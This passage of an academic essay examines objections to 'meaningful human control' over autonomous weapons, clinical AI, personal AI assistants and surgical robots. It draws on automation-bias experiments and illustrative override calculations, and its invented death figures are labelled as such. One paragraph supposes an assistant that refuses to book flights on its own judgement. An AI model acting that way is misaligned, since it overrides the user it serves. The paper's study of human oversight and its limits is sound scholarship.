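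The floor makes the principle more definite, but only by ranking safety above the other purposes. Heyns could not accept that ranking, because he would forbid machines to kill without human control even if they saved lives.

Constructive ambiguity is also of little use outside diplomacy. A hospital has to tell its night staff what to do and can't postpone a disagreement for two years, as negotiators can.

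### The nine operational principles

Supporters can also try to reduce the vagueness by listing what meaningful human control requires. The Center for a New American Security proposed that operators need to make informed decisions, with sufficient information and proper training. Crootof expects states to argue next about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper", but she still thinks such lists move the debate in a productive direction.

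Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, made one of the most ambitious attempts to specify the principle in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2025). Calvert compared work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare with related ideas about oversight and design, and derived nine principles meant for any autonomous system. The last column of the table gives a question that each principle leaves to the people who apply it.

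| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distal and proximal distinction | Separate people who shape the system from a distance, such as regulators, from those close to its operation | Whose control comes first if they conflict |
| Tracing | At least one capable person knows the system's limits and her own responsibility | How much she has to know |
| Tracking | The system responds to human reasons, and people can contest its performance | Whose reasons count, and how much |
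| Integrated system perspective | Identify and test the parts of the system, including the institutions around it | Where the system ends |
| Evaluation and design | Use the concept to design new systems and to check existing ones | How much control is enough to pass |
| Distal and proximal updating | Improve the system through redesign, new rules, training and experience | When to stop using it instead |
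| Co-creation | Involve a broad range of affected people in design and evaluation | Who decides if they disagree |
| Joint human-machine control | Make the roles of the person and the machine explicit | Which tasks the person must keep |
| Redundancy | Build in safeguards in case something fails | How much risk is acceptable |

These principles make the phrase more concrete. A hospital that followed them would have to write down who can influence a system, what each person knows and who steps in when it fails. This might have prevented the problem with the adaptive opioid pump, where the engineers and the doctors each relied on the other to deal with drug interactions. The principles also address two of the ambiguous words by requiring designers to list the humans involved and the parts of the system each one controls.

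But they mostly leave the answers to the user. In a short healthcare example, Calvert says the hospital must define whether doctors, hospitals or suppliers bear ultimate responsibility for a program's diagnoses. The word "human" left this same question open, and the example adds an instruction to answer it. Calvert also suggests that doctors approve each diagnosis before treatment. This may be sensible, but the nine principles would equally allow a doctor to supervise and intervene only when something looked wrong. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, and leaves out of the paper's scope the technical details of how a system responds to human reasons.

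Calvert sees the concept's breadth as a strength because it can absorb good ideas from elsewhere, including one that was meant as an alternative to it. The engineer Mary Cummings argued that people make mistakes when they work with automated weapons, and that machines that outperform people at a task should be certified to take it over. Calvert replies that certification is a form of meaningful human control, since the certifier is a human with a role in the system. This breadth is useful in a checklist but weakens a norm. If certifying a weapon to choose its own targets can count as controlling it, State Z may have been right, and those who accepted the principle to forbid such weapons have gained very little.

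The principles also do not rank safety, responsibility and dignity. Two hospitals could use the same program for intensive care beds and follow all nine principles, yet one could keep the night doctor in the decision while the other left her out.

The objection therefore succeeds against the bare phrase "meaningful human control", and against the nine principles when people expect them to settle what control is for. It is much weaker against a rule that names a purpose and applies it to a particular use. A hospital could require that a doctor who has examined the patients decides who gets the bed, with at least ten minutes to think and the program's main reasons in front of her. This rule is not too vague to follow, because staff would know whether they had followed it, though someone might still complain that ten minutes is too long or that the doctor will agree with the program anyway.

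## The objection that people cannot exercise the control it demands

Some critics object that meaningful human control demands more knowledge, attention and independence than people have when they work with fast and complicated machines. For example, a hospital can give its night doctor ten minutes to decide, a program's main reasons for its suggestion and full authority to refuse, and she may still agree with whatever the program suggests. She would have followed a clear rule but would hardly be in control. These critics think this is what usually happens when people oversee automated systems.

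### Speed, opacity and judgement in weapons

Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* is mainly about weapons that still have a person in or on the loop. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army system for ground vehicles meant to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than a crew working by hand. ATLAS shows a list of "objects of interest" to the operator, who makes the choice. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, looks for targets in drone footage in a similar way.

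Schwarz takes her standard from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory also underlies the Delft account. To make a moral decision, a person must see herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and decide by a process that is her own and free of undue influence. Schwarz argues that AI weapons undermine these conditions in three ways.

The first reason is that people make most decisions quickly and automatically, and deliberate only when something seems new or difficult. When they think automatically, they ignore missing evidence and fit fragments of information into a familiar story. The faster a system works, the more its operator relies on this kind of thinking. People also tend to treat a complicated machine as an expert with intentions of its own. Schwarz cites a 2017 master's thesis from Delft in which military personnel attributed something like a mind to autonomous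 weapons. Training might help, but frequent software updates force operators to keep relearning the system.

The second reason is opacity. Engineers can specify a neural network's goal without being able to follow how the network reaches it, and an operator who doesn't know what data it learned from can't tell when to distrust it. Schwarz compares a program that recommends a target with a commander who recommends one. If the commander is prejudiced against people with dark skin, the operator may know this from working with him and can challenge the order. If the program has the same bias, it is hidden from her because it lies in data she has never seen.

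The third is speed. Naval defence systems such as Phalanx complete their task within seconds. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people may realise too late that they should turn off a machine that works faster than they do. Schwarz adds that systems that predict events and recommend actions create a sense of urgency that discourages people from stopping to think.

Speed is the easiest of these problems to answer. It rules out human approval of each shot, but an officer can still decide beforehand whether to switch the gun on and what it may fire at. Opacity is more serious because it also affects control in advance, which requires the officer to predict what the gun will do within the limits she sets.

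The comparison with the prejudiced commander is less convincing. An army can test a program, but not a commander, on thousands of pictures of people with different skin colours and tell operators how often the program errs for each group. Schwarz could reply that battlefields rarely look like test pictures. That is a good reason to distrust a program in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show that operators will always know less about a program's biases than about a colleague's.

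Schwarz is "doubtful" whether people can keep enough control over such weapons to make morally meaningful decisions. She also fears that soldiers who leave these decisions to machines will gradually lose the ability to make them.

### A principle that could permit too much

Schwarz worries that the principle could permit too much. Suppose an army buys a targeting program, has an officer pick each target from the program's list, and declares the weapon to be under meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model allows this by default, since a person chooses among suggested targets. But if the officer nearly always takes the first suggestion, she isn't really deciding, and the principle has only made the weapon look acceptable.

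Strictly speaking, the principle forbids this weapon, because the officer is not in control of it. But an inspector can check that there is an officer and a list more easily than whether the officer thinks about the list. In a 2018 post on the Red Cross's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz warned against confusing the legal concept with the ability to make moral decisions. She would still keep the concept in law, because it secures a minimum of human involvement and counters the idea that full autonomy is inevitable.

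Ben Green raised the same problem about government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. All of them assume that people can do this effectively, but Green found that the evidence suggests they cannot. He later gave the example of people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). These reviewers have many cases and little time, and they may not be good at judging them anyway.

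If Green is right, a powerless overseer could be worse than none. An agency that knew nobody was checking its algorithm might test it more carefully or decide not to buy it.

### How often people notice a machine's mistakes

In most of the recent experiments, researchers show doctors wrong advice from an AI system and see how many follow it. A good experiment also needs to measure how doctors do on the same or similar cases without the advice, because a case the system gets wrong may be hard for anyone.

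Four studies allow this comparison. In one, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), researchers made the AI label eight normal chest X-rays as abnormal. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw a program's suggestions with physicians who could not see them while the program ran in the background.

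The fourth comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024), in which 109 clinicians decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), replying to a comment on the study, counted what happened in 1,508 diagnoses in which the AI also explained its advice.

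The table shows only cases in which the AI was wrong. Some of the percentages are worked out from the published counts.

| Cases | Mistake | Without seeing the AI's advice | After seeing its wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with a cancer the AI missed | Missing the cancer | 29% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays the AI wrongly called abnormal | Calling them abnormal | 51% | 81–86% |
| Simulated consultations with a wrong suggestion | Giving the same wrong diagnosis | 40% | 57% |
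| Skin lesions the AI misjudged | Misjudging them too | 51% | 66% |

Doctors made more mistakes after wrong advice in every study, although the difference in the simulated consultations could be due to chance. They still used some judgement of their own, finding 39 per cent of the cancers that the mammogram software missed, but they found 71 per cent of them without the software. They may also have searched less with the software, since their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second.

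In the skin study, clinicians working alone had correctly made 146 diagnoses that the AI got wrong. In 64 of these (44 per cent), the clinician abandoned the correct diagnosis for the AI's answer. Some might have switched anyway, because clinicians are not perfectly consistent from one session to the next. But when the clinician and the AI had both been right, the clinician switched to a wrong answer only 7 per cent of the time.

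The 15 best clinicians seemed to suffer most, with their errors rising from 26 to 38 in 205 diagnoses. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each had judged only about 14 lesions. Some of them probably counted as the best partly through luck and would have done worse the second time even without AI.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put serious errors into ChatGPT's advice for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

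None of this shows that doctors do worse with AI overall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using AI. A program can improve the average result even if the person using it misses many of its mistakes.

These rates also do not carry over directly to a clinic, because the researchers chose or created many more errors than a good program would make. Rare errors do less harm in total, but people may also be less alert to them. The experiments support Schwarz's claims about weapons only indirectly, because no one in them was choosing targets.

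### The estimate for false confirmation

A doctor has even less reason to look again when she is wrong and the program agrees with her. Omeljančiuk and colleagues treat the estimate of 5 to 30 per cent for such false confirmations as an empirical finding. But Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, got this range mainly from a calculation. They multiplied two error rates:

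false confirmation rate = (1 − AI's accuracy) × (1 − doctor's accuracy).

If the program and the doctor are each right 80 per cent of the time, the rate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, which is below the range. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, it is 1 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, two equally accurate judges would each have to be wrong about 55 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite reviews in which the lowest accuracy was 55 per cent for AI and 53 per cent for physicians. Together these give a rate of 21 per cent, so their sources don't support the upper end of the range.

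The formula also assumes that the program and the doctor make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because some cases are hard for both. In the skin study, the AI was wrong in 296 of the 1,508 diagnoses and the clinicians, working alone, in 509. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 100. Both were actually wrong in 150, so the formula can also give too low a figure.

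Its other assumption, that doctors never notice a false confirmation, is closer to the truth. Clinicians in the skin study kept their mistaken diagnosis in 131 of those 150 cases, which is 8.7 per cent of all diagnoses. That figure is better evidence than the range of 5 to 30 per cent, although it covers only one task.

The assumption came from a small experiment, which Rosenbacke (2025) describes in the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*. Eleven physicians diagnosed ten children who might have had recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with AI and finally with AI that explained itself. Rosenbacke set the AI to be wrong in 40 per cent of cases. False confirmations made up 22 per cent of the diagnoses, a figure that would have been lower with a more accurate AI. The explanations led a physician to question the diagnosis in only one of 48 cases. One physician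 said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

When the AI confirms a mistake the doctor has already made, it gives her false confidence and removes a reason to check. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel had proposed that a hospital should seek another human opinion only when the AI disagrees with the doctor, which would leave false confirmations unreviewed. Rosenbacke and colleagues reject this rule but think it impractical to seek another human opinion every time, so they would let the doctor decide when to seek one, based on the uncertainty, the stakes and the patient's wishes. But a doctor whose mistake the AI has just confirmed would make that decision with false confidence.

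### Control over personal AI assistants

Doctors in these experiments considered one piece of advice at a time, but an AI agent that runs errands may take dozens of steps that its user never sees. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) ask whether the four Delft properties could guide the design of agents that book travel, answer emails or negotiate contracts. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

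To satisfy all four properties, a user would have to know what the assistant should and should not do, understand its plans and their consequences, and be able to watch it and intervene. But people want an assistant so that they don't have to do this. Kuilman and colleagues point out that a human assistant who needs constant checking creates work instead of saving it. They borrow the term "control paradox" from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci for the risk that people who give up direct control to make life easier end up losing control entirely.

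Someone also has to decide what the assistant's duties are. Suppose it negotiates a job contract. If it pursues only its user's gain, it may accept a well-paid job with no career prospects, and if everyone's assistant bargains this way, some people will bear most of the burden. If it also takes other people's welfare into account, the user can disown a bad result by saying that the assistant acted for the greater good.

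Another difficulty is deciding which of a user's wishes an assistant should follow. It could act on what she wants now or on what she would want with more time and knowledge. The second may serve her better but makes the assistant's mistakes harder to recognise. If it turns down an invitation she would have accepted, she may assume it knows best even when it is wrong.

An assistant might even refuse to consider flights because most people want fewer of them. Kuilman and colleagues note that it could then be under meaningful human control but not its user's control. The principle doesn't specify which human should have control, and this omission matters more for a personal assistant than for most machines because the assistant acts in one person's name.

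Kuilman and colleagues think too many questions are still open for the four properties to serve as firm design requirements, partly because companies have been vague about what these assistants will do. They do not conclude that control is impossible. A user can already exercise some control in advance, for example by setting a spending limit or forbidding the assistant to sign contracts. This works well for a narrow task, but the more kinds of task the assistant takes on, the harder it is to foresee which limits will matter. Asking the user to approve every step would bring back the work she wanted to avoid, and if she behaved like the doctors in the experiments, she would still approve many of the mistakes.

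### Three conclusions from the same evidence

If people usually miss the mistakes of the systems they oversee, one could avoid using those systems, redesign them, or give up the principle. The evidence alone does not support any of these responses.

Experiments measure what overseers do, and their mistakes alone do not show that they lacked control. A driver who forgets to check her mirror still has control of the car. Concluding that overseers lack control requires the further assumption that ordinary people could not reasonably have done better in the same conditions. This assumption is more plausible when many trained doctors make the same kind of mistake, and less plausible when a small change to their work would prevent it.

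The conclusion that a system should not be used follows only if the principle is right, if it outweighs the good the system would do, and if no feasible redesign would give people control. These premises are fairly plausible for a weapon that searches a wide area for people to attack, since an army can leave it in storage. They are much harder to defend for a program that helps radiologists find cancer, because without it patients would depend on doctors who also miss cancers.

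**Redesign** requires a practical design that gives people real control without losing most of the benefit. There is some evidence that small changes help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by their dark and light cells, with advice from an AI that was wrong on one kind of sample. People made errors on 29 per cent of those samples if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20 per cent if they had read that it was 80 per cent correct, and 13 per cent if they had read that it was 20 per cent wrong. The last two descriptions mean the same thing, so using the better wording loses no information. But the task was far simpler than diagnosis, and people still made some errors even with the best wording.

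Other remedies look weaker. Rosenbacke and colleagues want doctors to decide before they see the AI's advice, but the physicians in Rosenbacke's experiment did so and still accepted the false confirmations. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found that clinicians' scores did not differ significantly between those who used AI as a first opinion and those who used it as a second. Explanations had little effect in the skin study. Clinicians who had been wrong on their own rejected correct advice in 160 of 359 cases when it came with an explanation, and in 170 when it did not. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that explanations can make doctors defer to a program that is wrong.

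A more promising redesign moves some of the control to an earlier stage. A hospital can test a program on patients like its own, restrict it to the cases it handles well, and regularly have doctors read a sample of scans without seeing the program's results. The experiments are not evidence against this approach, because they tested people judging cases one at a time. The approach requires the hospital to predict how the program will behave, so Schwarz's point about opacity still applies. For programs that advise doctors, redesign seems the best response to the evidence so far, as long as hospitals measure whether it works.

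The case for **dropping the principle** depends on the premise that going without the machine would be worse than using it with nobody answerable for what it does. This is most plausible when a patient will die unless the machine acts before anyone has time to decide. The idea that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible isn't enough, because a hospital can always comply with the principle by leaving the machine switched off.

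## The argument for giving up control in a medical emergency

In 2019 Ficuciello and colleagues, a group of engineers with a surgeon and a philosopher, suggested that a robot might one day be able to stabilise, faster than any surgeon, a patient who is bleeding to death. The surgeon might then have to let it work without being able to intervene. They otherwise support meaningful human control, and they justify this exception by beneficence.

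### The six levels of surgical autonomy

The name "surgical robot" is a little misleading, because most of these machines, including the widely used da Vinci, do no part of the operation on their own. The surgeon moves a set of controls, and the robot's instruments copy her movements inside the patient on a smaller scale and without her hand tremor.

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale that runs from robots like this to a machine that operates without a human. Ficuciello and colleagues used the scale to work out what a surgeon must do at levels 0 to 3 to keep meaningful control. They set no duties for levels 4 and 5 because they did not expect such robots in the foreseeable future.

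| Level | What the robot does | Example | What the surgeon must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | da Vinci | Check that the instruments move as she intends |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or restrains her while she stays in continuous control | A robot that resists when her tool nears a forbidden area | Judge its corrections and override the wrong ones |
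| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task she has chosen | ROBODOC, which mills bone for hip implants | Watch with her hands free and step in promptly |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out if she approves | CyberKnife, which plans how to deliver radiation | Understand the plan, compare it with others and decide in time |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | An imagined "robotic resident" that performs a whole operation | None set |
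| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with no human | None | None set |

At level 0, the robot's design gives the surgeon control, since the robot only tries to reproduce her hand movements. At level 1, the robot can resist her movements. For example, its software may set a boundary around a nerve and make the tool harder to push toward it. If the boundary is in the wrong place, she needs enough time and information to notice and overrule it. This is fairly easy if she drew the boundary herself. If the robot learned where to draw it from recordings of other surgeons, she has to check it more often, because the results of machine learning are less certain.

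Level 2 robots can be very good at their one task. In a comparison of 78 hip replacements, no patient treated with ROBODOC fractured a thighbone during the operation, and the implants fitted better than when surgeons prepared the bone by hand. Another robot, STAR, stitched together the intestine of an anaesthetised pig and did better than expert surgeons on several measures. A surgeon must supervise STAR more closely than ROBODOC, and must also judge whether it is adapting correctly as the soft tissue moves.

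At level 3 the surgeon has to assess a plan she did not make. Ficuciello and colleagues think robots may need to explain their plans for her to do this properly. Robots now learn to plan from the work of human surgeons. If they instead learned mainly from the plans and results of other robots, surgeons might find the robots' reasoning much harder to follow. Surgeons would also need training to resist automation bias.

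The surgeon's duties therefore become more demanding as the robot does more. She can see in a moment whether an instrument went where she intended, but comparing two plans for repairing an artery takes longer, and in an emergency she may not have time.

Yang and colleagues wrote that at levels 1 to 4 the doctor is "still in control to a significant extent". They seem to have meant this as a description, since they explained that the robot is essentially carrying out the doctor's commands. Ficuciello and colleagues treat the doctor's control as an ethical requirement, and then ask whether an emergency could justify breaking it.

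### From beneficence to giving up control

They first suggest that some robots may plan and act so much faster than people that patients would be better off if the robot started by default. The surgeon would then have only a veto, and very little time to use it. They then ask whether some emergencies could justify giving her no power over the robot at all. Their possible example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery wall that can burst. The first task is to stabilise the patient, which doctors can do from inside the blood vessel, and a robot might do this more quickly.

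The argument seems to need six premises:

1. Doctors should do what is best for the patient.
2. In some emergencies, the patient's survival depends on how soon somebody completes a limited task, such as stopping a bleed.
3. A robot could complete this task sooner than a surgeon, and do it well enough.
4. Giving the surgeon time to judge the robot's plan would cost more lives than it saved.
5. Without that time, she does not have meaningful control.
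6. When meaningful control conflicts with the patient's survival in this way, survival comes first.

In these emergencies, the surgeon should therefore let the robot do the task without meaningful human control. Ficuciello and colleagues say only that the surgeon may have to give up control in some such situations.

The fourth premise is a factual claim for which they have no figures. The fifth follows from their understanding of "meaningful", which excludes approval by someone who lacks the time or information to make an informed judgement. The argument depends most on the sixth, a moral claim that they mostly take for granted.

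The claim is plausible, though. Someone who rejects it has to say that a patient should die so that somebody can properly answer for how the hospital treated her. A supporter of the principle might reply that hospitals take more care when somebody is answerable, so more patients survive in the long run. That may be true, but it is a claim about what benefits patients, and evidence could show that the claim is false for a particular robot. The appeal to dignity is also weaker here than in war, because the robot is used to save the person it acts on.

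In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use weapons and surgical robots as their two case studies of how people and machines should share control. A surgical robot, unlike most weapons, can cause a death by waiting for approval as well as by acting. This difference helps explain how Tamburrini can accept the exception for surgery while he and Amoroso want a person to choose or approve nearly every weapon target.

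Ficuciello and colleagues keep the exception narrow. They propose *restricted unconditional autonomy*, in which the robot plans and carries out one limited part of the treatment unconditionally. They place it between levels 3 and 4, because it seems less technically remote than a robot that performs whole operations. But this placement makes the proposal sound milder than it is, because the scale combines how much a robot does with how closely somebody watches it, and the two can vary independently. A level 4 robot does much more, but a doctor supervises it throughout, whereas nobody can interfere while the emergency robot does its one small task. In that respect, the emergency robot has more autonomy.

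They suggest that hospitals might grant this autonomy after comparing the robot's results with those of surgeons. But they foresee that very small instruments working inside blood vessels might eventually do things no surgeon can do, which would leave no human results for comparison. Researchers could still compare the robot with whatever treatment patients would otherwise receive, but they would learn little about whether a surgeon's supervision would improve the robot's work.

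### Microsurgery and the missing specialist

Ficuciello and colleagues returned to the subject in their 2024 chapter, where they discussed emergency surgery together with microsurgery. Both give engineers reasons to make robots more autonomous than they are now, and they found possible tensions in both between keeping human control and doing what is best for the patient.

In microsurgery, the difficulty is skill more than speed. Microsurgeons work under magnification to join tiny blood vessels and nerves, for example when they reattach a severed finger or rebuild a breast after cancer. Few people can do this, and according to the 2019 paper, demand will probably grow as populations age and more people develop conditions such as diabetes. A robot that stitched the vessels by itself would let less experienced surgeons offer these operations.

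But a surgeon who couldn't do the stitching herself may not notice when the robot does it badly. Hospitals could let only experts supervise the robot, but then patients with no expert nearby gain nothing from it, and if anyone can supervise it, the supervision may be worth very little. The 2019 paper raises the question of whether training could remove this tension but doesn't answer it. Training could probably help somewhat, since recognising bad work is often easier than doing good work. A supervisor who spots a bad stitch but can't repair it still needs an expert, though in a planned operation there may be time to call one.

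The two difficulties can also occur together, and the argument may be strongest when they do. Suppose a patient with a burst aneurysm arrives at night at a small hospital whose nearest specialist is two hours away. Because the robot is already in the building, it could save time even if it worked no faster than the specialist. The doctor on duty would have the power to override it, but she has never treated an aneurysm.

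Cost might prevent this. Other researchers had argued for level 5 robots partly because they could bring good surgery to remote areas. Ficuciello and colleagues replied that such robots might be so expensive that they would benefit only rich patients and people with no other option, such as astronauts or soldiers wounded in enemy territory. A robot with a single task might be cheaper, but a small hospital would still have to buy a machine it rarely used.

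### What an override saves and what it costs

The fourth premise is about numbers. A surgeon with an override can save patients by catching the robot's mistakes. She can also lose patients, either because the robot has to pause for her or because she stops it when it was right. An override therefore improves survival only if

robot's error rate × share of errors caught in time > share lost to delay + share lost to wrong interventions.

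In an invented example, a robot treats 100 patients with burst aneurysms and makes a fatal mistake in 4 of them, while the other 96 survive. If the hospital gave the surgeon an override and made the robot pause before each critical step so that she could use it, she would catch half of the mistakes and save 2 patients. But 5 others would die because of the pauses, and 1 because she interrupted the robot wrongly. The number of deaths would rise from 4 to 8.

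If the pauses and the wrong interventions each cause only 0.5 deaths per hundred patients, the override still saves 2 patients but causes 1 death, so one more patient survives than if the robot had worked alone.

| Deaths per 100 patients (invented figures) | Robot alone | Override with long delays | Override with short delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the robot's mistakes | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| From delay | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
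| From wrong interventions | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **4** | **8** | **3** |

The result depends heavily on how good the robot is. With long delays, the override would save lives overall only if the robot made fatal mistakes in more than 12 per cent of patients. With short delays, 2 per cent would be enough. So an override worth having today could become harmful as the robot improves, unless surgeons also become quicker or make fewer wrong interventions.

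Requiring the surgeon to approve each step makes the robot wait, but giving her the power to stop it while it works needn't cause any delay. If the hospital in the example with long delays removed the pauses but kept a stop button, nobody would die from delay. If the surgeon still caught half of the mistakes, the button would save 2 patients and lead to 1 death. She would probably catch fewer without the pauses. If she caught a quarter, the button would save 1 patient and lead to 1 death, so the total number of deaths would be the same as without it.

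Speed is therefore a good reason not to make the robot wait for approval, but it isn't a reason to remove the stop button. To justify removing it, a hospital would need evidence that surgeons under pressure do more harm than good when they use the button. A surgeon might, for example, mistake an unfamiliar movement for an error and stop the robot with a vessel half closed, which could be worse than letting it finish.

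### What the sum leaves out

The sum includes only deaths. If the robot's mistakes tend to kill patients and the delays tend to leave them with a weak arm, a hospital should prefer the delays even if they harm more people.

It also assumes that the error rate is fixed. A faulty software update could raise the rate from 4 per cent to 40 per cent in every hospital on the same day, which is unlikely to happen with surgeons. One reason for an override is to guard against this. However, a hospital that checked its results after every patient could switch the robot off before the next one, so it would not need the power to interrupt a procedure. Patients treated before anyone noticed the fault would still face the higher error rate.

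The surgeon's ability to catch the robot's mistakes may change too. Yang and colleagues expect that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills may decline as robots take over more of the work. A surgeon who catches half of the robot's mistakes in its first year might catch far fewer in its tenth, after years of rarely treating aneurysms by hand. For the override to remain useful, the hospital must let her practise.

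The real figures would also be hard to obtain. Nobody can count the mistakes a robot makes unsupervised until it has treated patients that way, and no responsible hospital would begin there. Researchers could start with simulators and animals, then have surgeons supervise the robot and record every intervention, but they still would not know what would have happened if the surgeon had not intervened. If mistakes were rare, they would also need a great many patients.

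The calculation also gives no weight to having a person who is answerable. People who think this matters for its own sake can add it, but they then have to say how many patients' lives they would give up for it. Four in a hundred seems far too many, but one in a hundred thousand might be acceptable, especially if having an answerable surgeon also makes it easier for a family to find out why somebody died.

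### Whether choosing and starting the robot is enough

A supporter of the principle can accept nearly all of the argument and still deny that the surgeon gives up control. Suppose she looks at the scan, decides that the robot is suitable for this patient and starts it. She has control in advance, because she knows what the robot will try to do and that she will answer for having used it.

This is a reply to the fifth premise. The Delft account is less strict than Ficuciello and colleagues' about when the surgeon has to exercise control, as its example of pilots and automatic collision avoidance shows. On the Delft account, a surgeon may have to give up her override in an emergency, but the principle never required her to have it at every moment.

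The difference is partly about words, but it affects what the hospital has to do. If the surgeon's choice is a form of control, the hospital has to make that choice a good one by testing the robot, deciding which kinds of bleeding it may treat, limiting how long it may keep trying, and training the surgeon to recognise patients the robot can't help. The principle requires none of this if the emergency is an exception to it. Treating the choice as a form of control therefore seems better for patients.

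Yet control in advance depends on predicting what the robot will do, which is hard when an artery is bleeding. When ROBODOC mills a thighbone, the surgeon has approved a plan made from a scan, and the bone will stay much as it was in the scan. A burst vessel changes from one moment to the next, and blood may hide it from the robot's camera. The robot would also choose its own strategy, so the surgeon would know its goal but not its method. She would therefore have less control in advance than in most operations.

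It also matters who starts the robot. If the surgeon starts it after seeing the scan, a person has decided that this patient should have this treatment. But the robot might detect a sudden bleed during another operation and begin by itself. The only human decision might then be one that a hospital committee made a year earlier about patients in general. The hospital could avoid this by requiring the surgeon to switch the emergency function on or off for each patient before the first cut, which would take a few seconds at a time when nobody is in a hurry.

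If the patient dies, people could still ask who was at fault. Ficuciello and colleagues hold that a surgeon who has carried out her duties of control can defend herself if she is blamed, and that someone else may then be responsible. She has no duty to intervene while the emergency robot is working, because she can't, so whether she is at fault depends on what she did beforehand. She is at fault if she used the robot on a patient whose arteries were too narrow for it and she could have known this. The manufacturer is at fault if the robot had a defect that proper testing would have revealed. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the death, but that also happens when people operate, and it doesn't mean anyone has escaped responsibility.

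Regulators could also set controls in advance. Yang and colleagues point out that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be practising medicine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical profession could license the robot, as it does human surgeons. A licence for one emergency task would be narrower than any surgeon's, and the profession could withdraw it after a run of bad results.

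### The robots that exist in 2026

No robot had restricted unconditional autonomy in 2019, as Ficuciello and colleagues acknowledged. The argument about what surgeons should do if such a robot existed could still hold, but the lack of one means that the third and fourth premises are guesses and that a manufacturer can't use the argument to defend a robot it already sells.

The surgical robots that American regulators have cleared are still far from taking control in an emergency. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, found 49 robots in FDA records of clearances from 2015 to December 2023. They put 42 (86 per cent) at level 1 autonomy, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three most advanced robots prepare bone for knee and hip implants, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair for transplants. Patients having these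 procedures would not normally die if the surgeon took another minute to approve the plan.

CorPath GRX, a level 2 robot, is more like the imagined aneurysm robot because it works inside blood vessels. But the doctor steers it with a joystick, and its automated movements only help her guide the instruments. Lee and colleagues note that with all the level 2 and 3 robots, the surgeon reviews the automated actions or plans and decides which ones the robot will carry out. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records, though these included all three at level 3. To let a robot act without a surgeon's approval, regulators would need much better evidence than they have usually had.

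More recent research is also mostly about supervised robots. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed robots in imaging, rehabilitation, surgery and outpatient care. They report that most systems still work in narrow settings, follow fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician, and that full autonomy is "rarely realistic" where safety is critical. They want a robot to slow down, stop or hand control back when uncertainty or risk increases.

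This advice is sensible for an ultrasound scan, but an emergency robot built to follow it would stop when the patient most needed it. Risk is highest when the artery is bleeding, which is also when the surgeon has the least time to take over. Engineers would have to decide in advance which dangers should make the robot stop and which should make it carry on.

A design from Turkey shows how researchers usually divide the work between doctor and robot. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, asked ten doctors, nurses and engineers about a tiny robot for removing growths from the womb and for sterilisation. Nobody has built a prototype. The robot would find its own way through the womb, but a doctor would have to approve every irreversible step, such as cutting tissue, and could pause the robot or pull it out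 at any time.

The experts considered a doctor's oversight essential, but the description they received already included it, so their answers are only weak evidence that they would have rejected a robot without it. Oversight also causes little harmful delay in procedures like these, because a growth in the womb can usually wait while the doctor thinks. With a burst aneurysm, however, the irreversible step of closing the vessel is also urgent.

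### Consent and what patients say they want

Some patients can decide for themselves before an emergency happens. A surgeon who is going to operate near a known aneurysm can explain that it might burst, that a robot would then try to stop the bleeding, and that the surgeon could not interrupt it. A patient who agrees has exercised some control in advance over what happens to her body. If she refuses, the hospital should not use the robot on her, even if it would improve her chances, because beneficence doesn't normally entitle doctors to force treatment on a competent adult.

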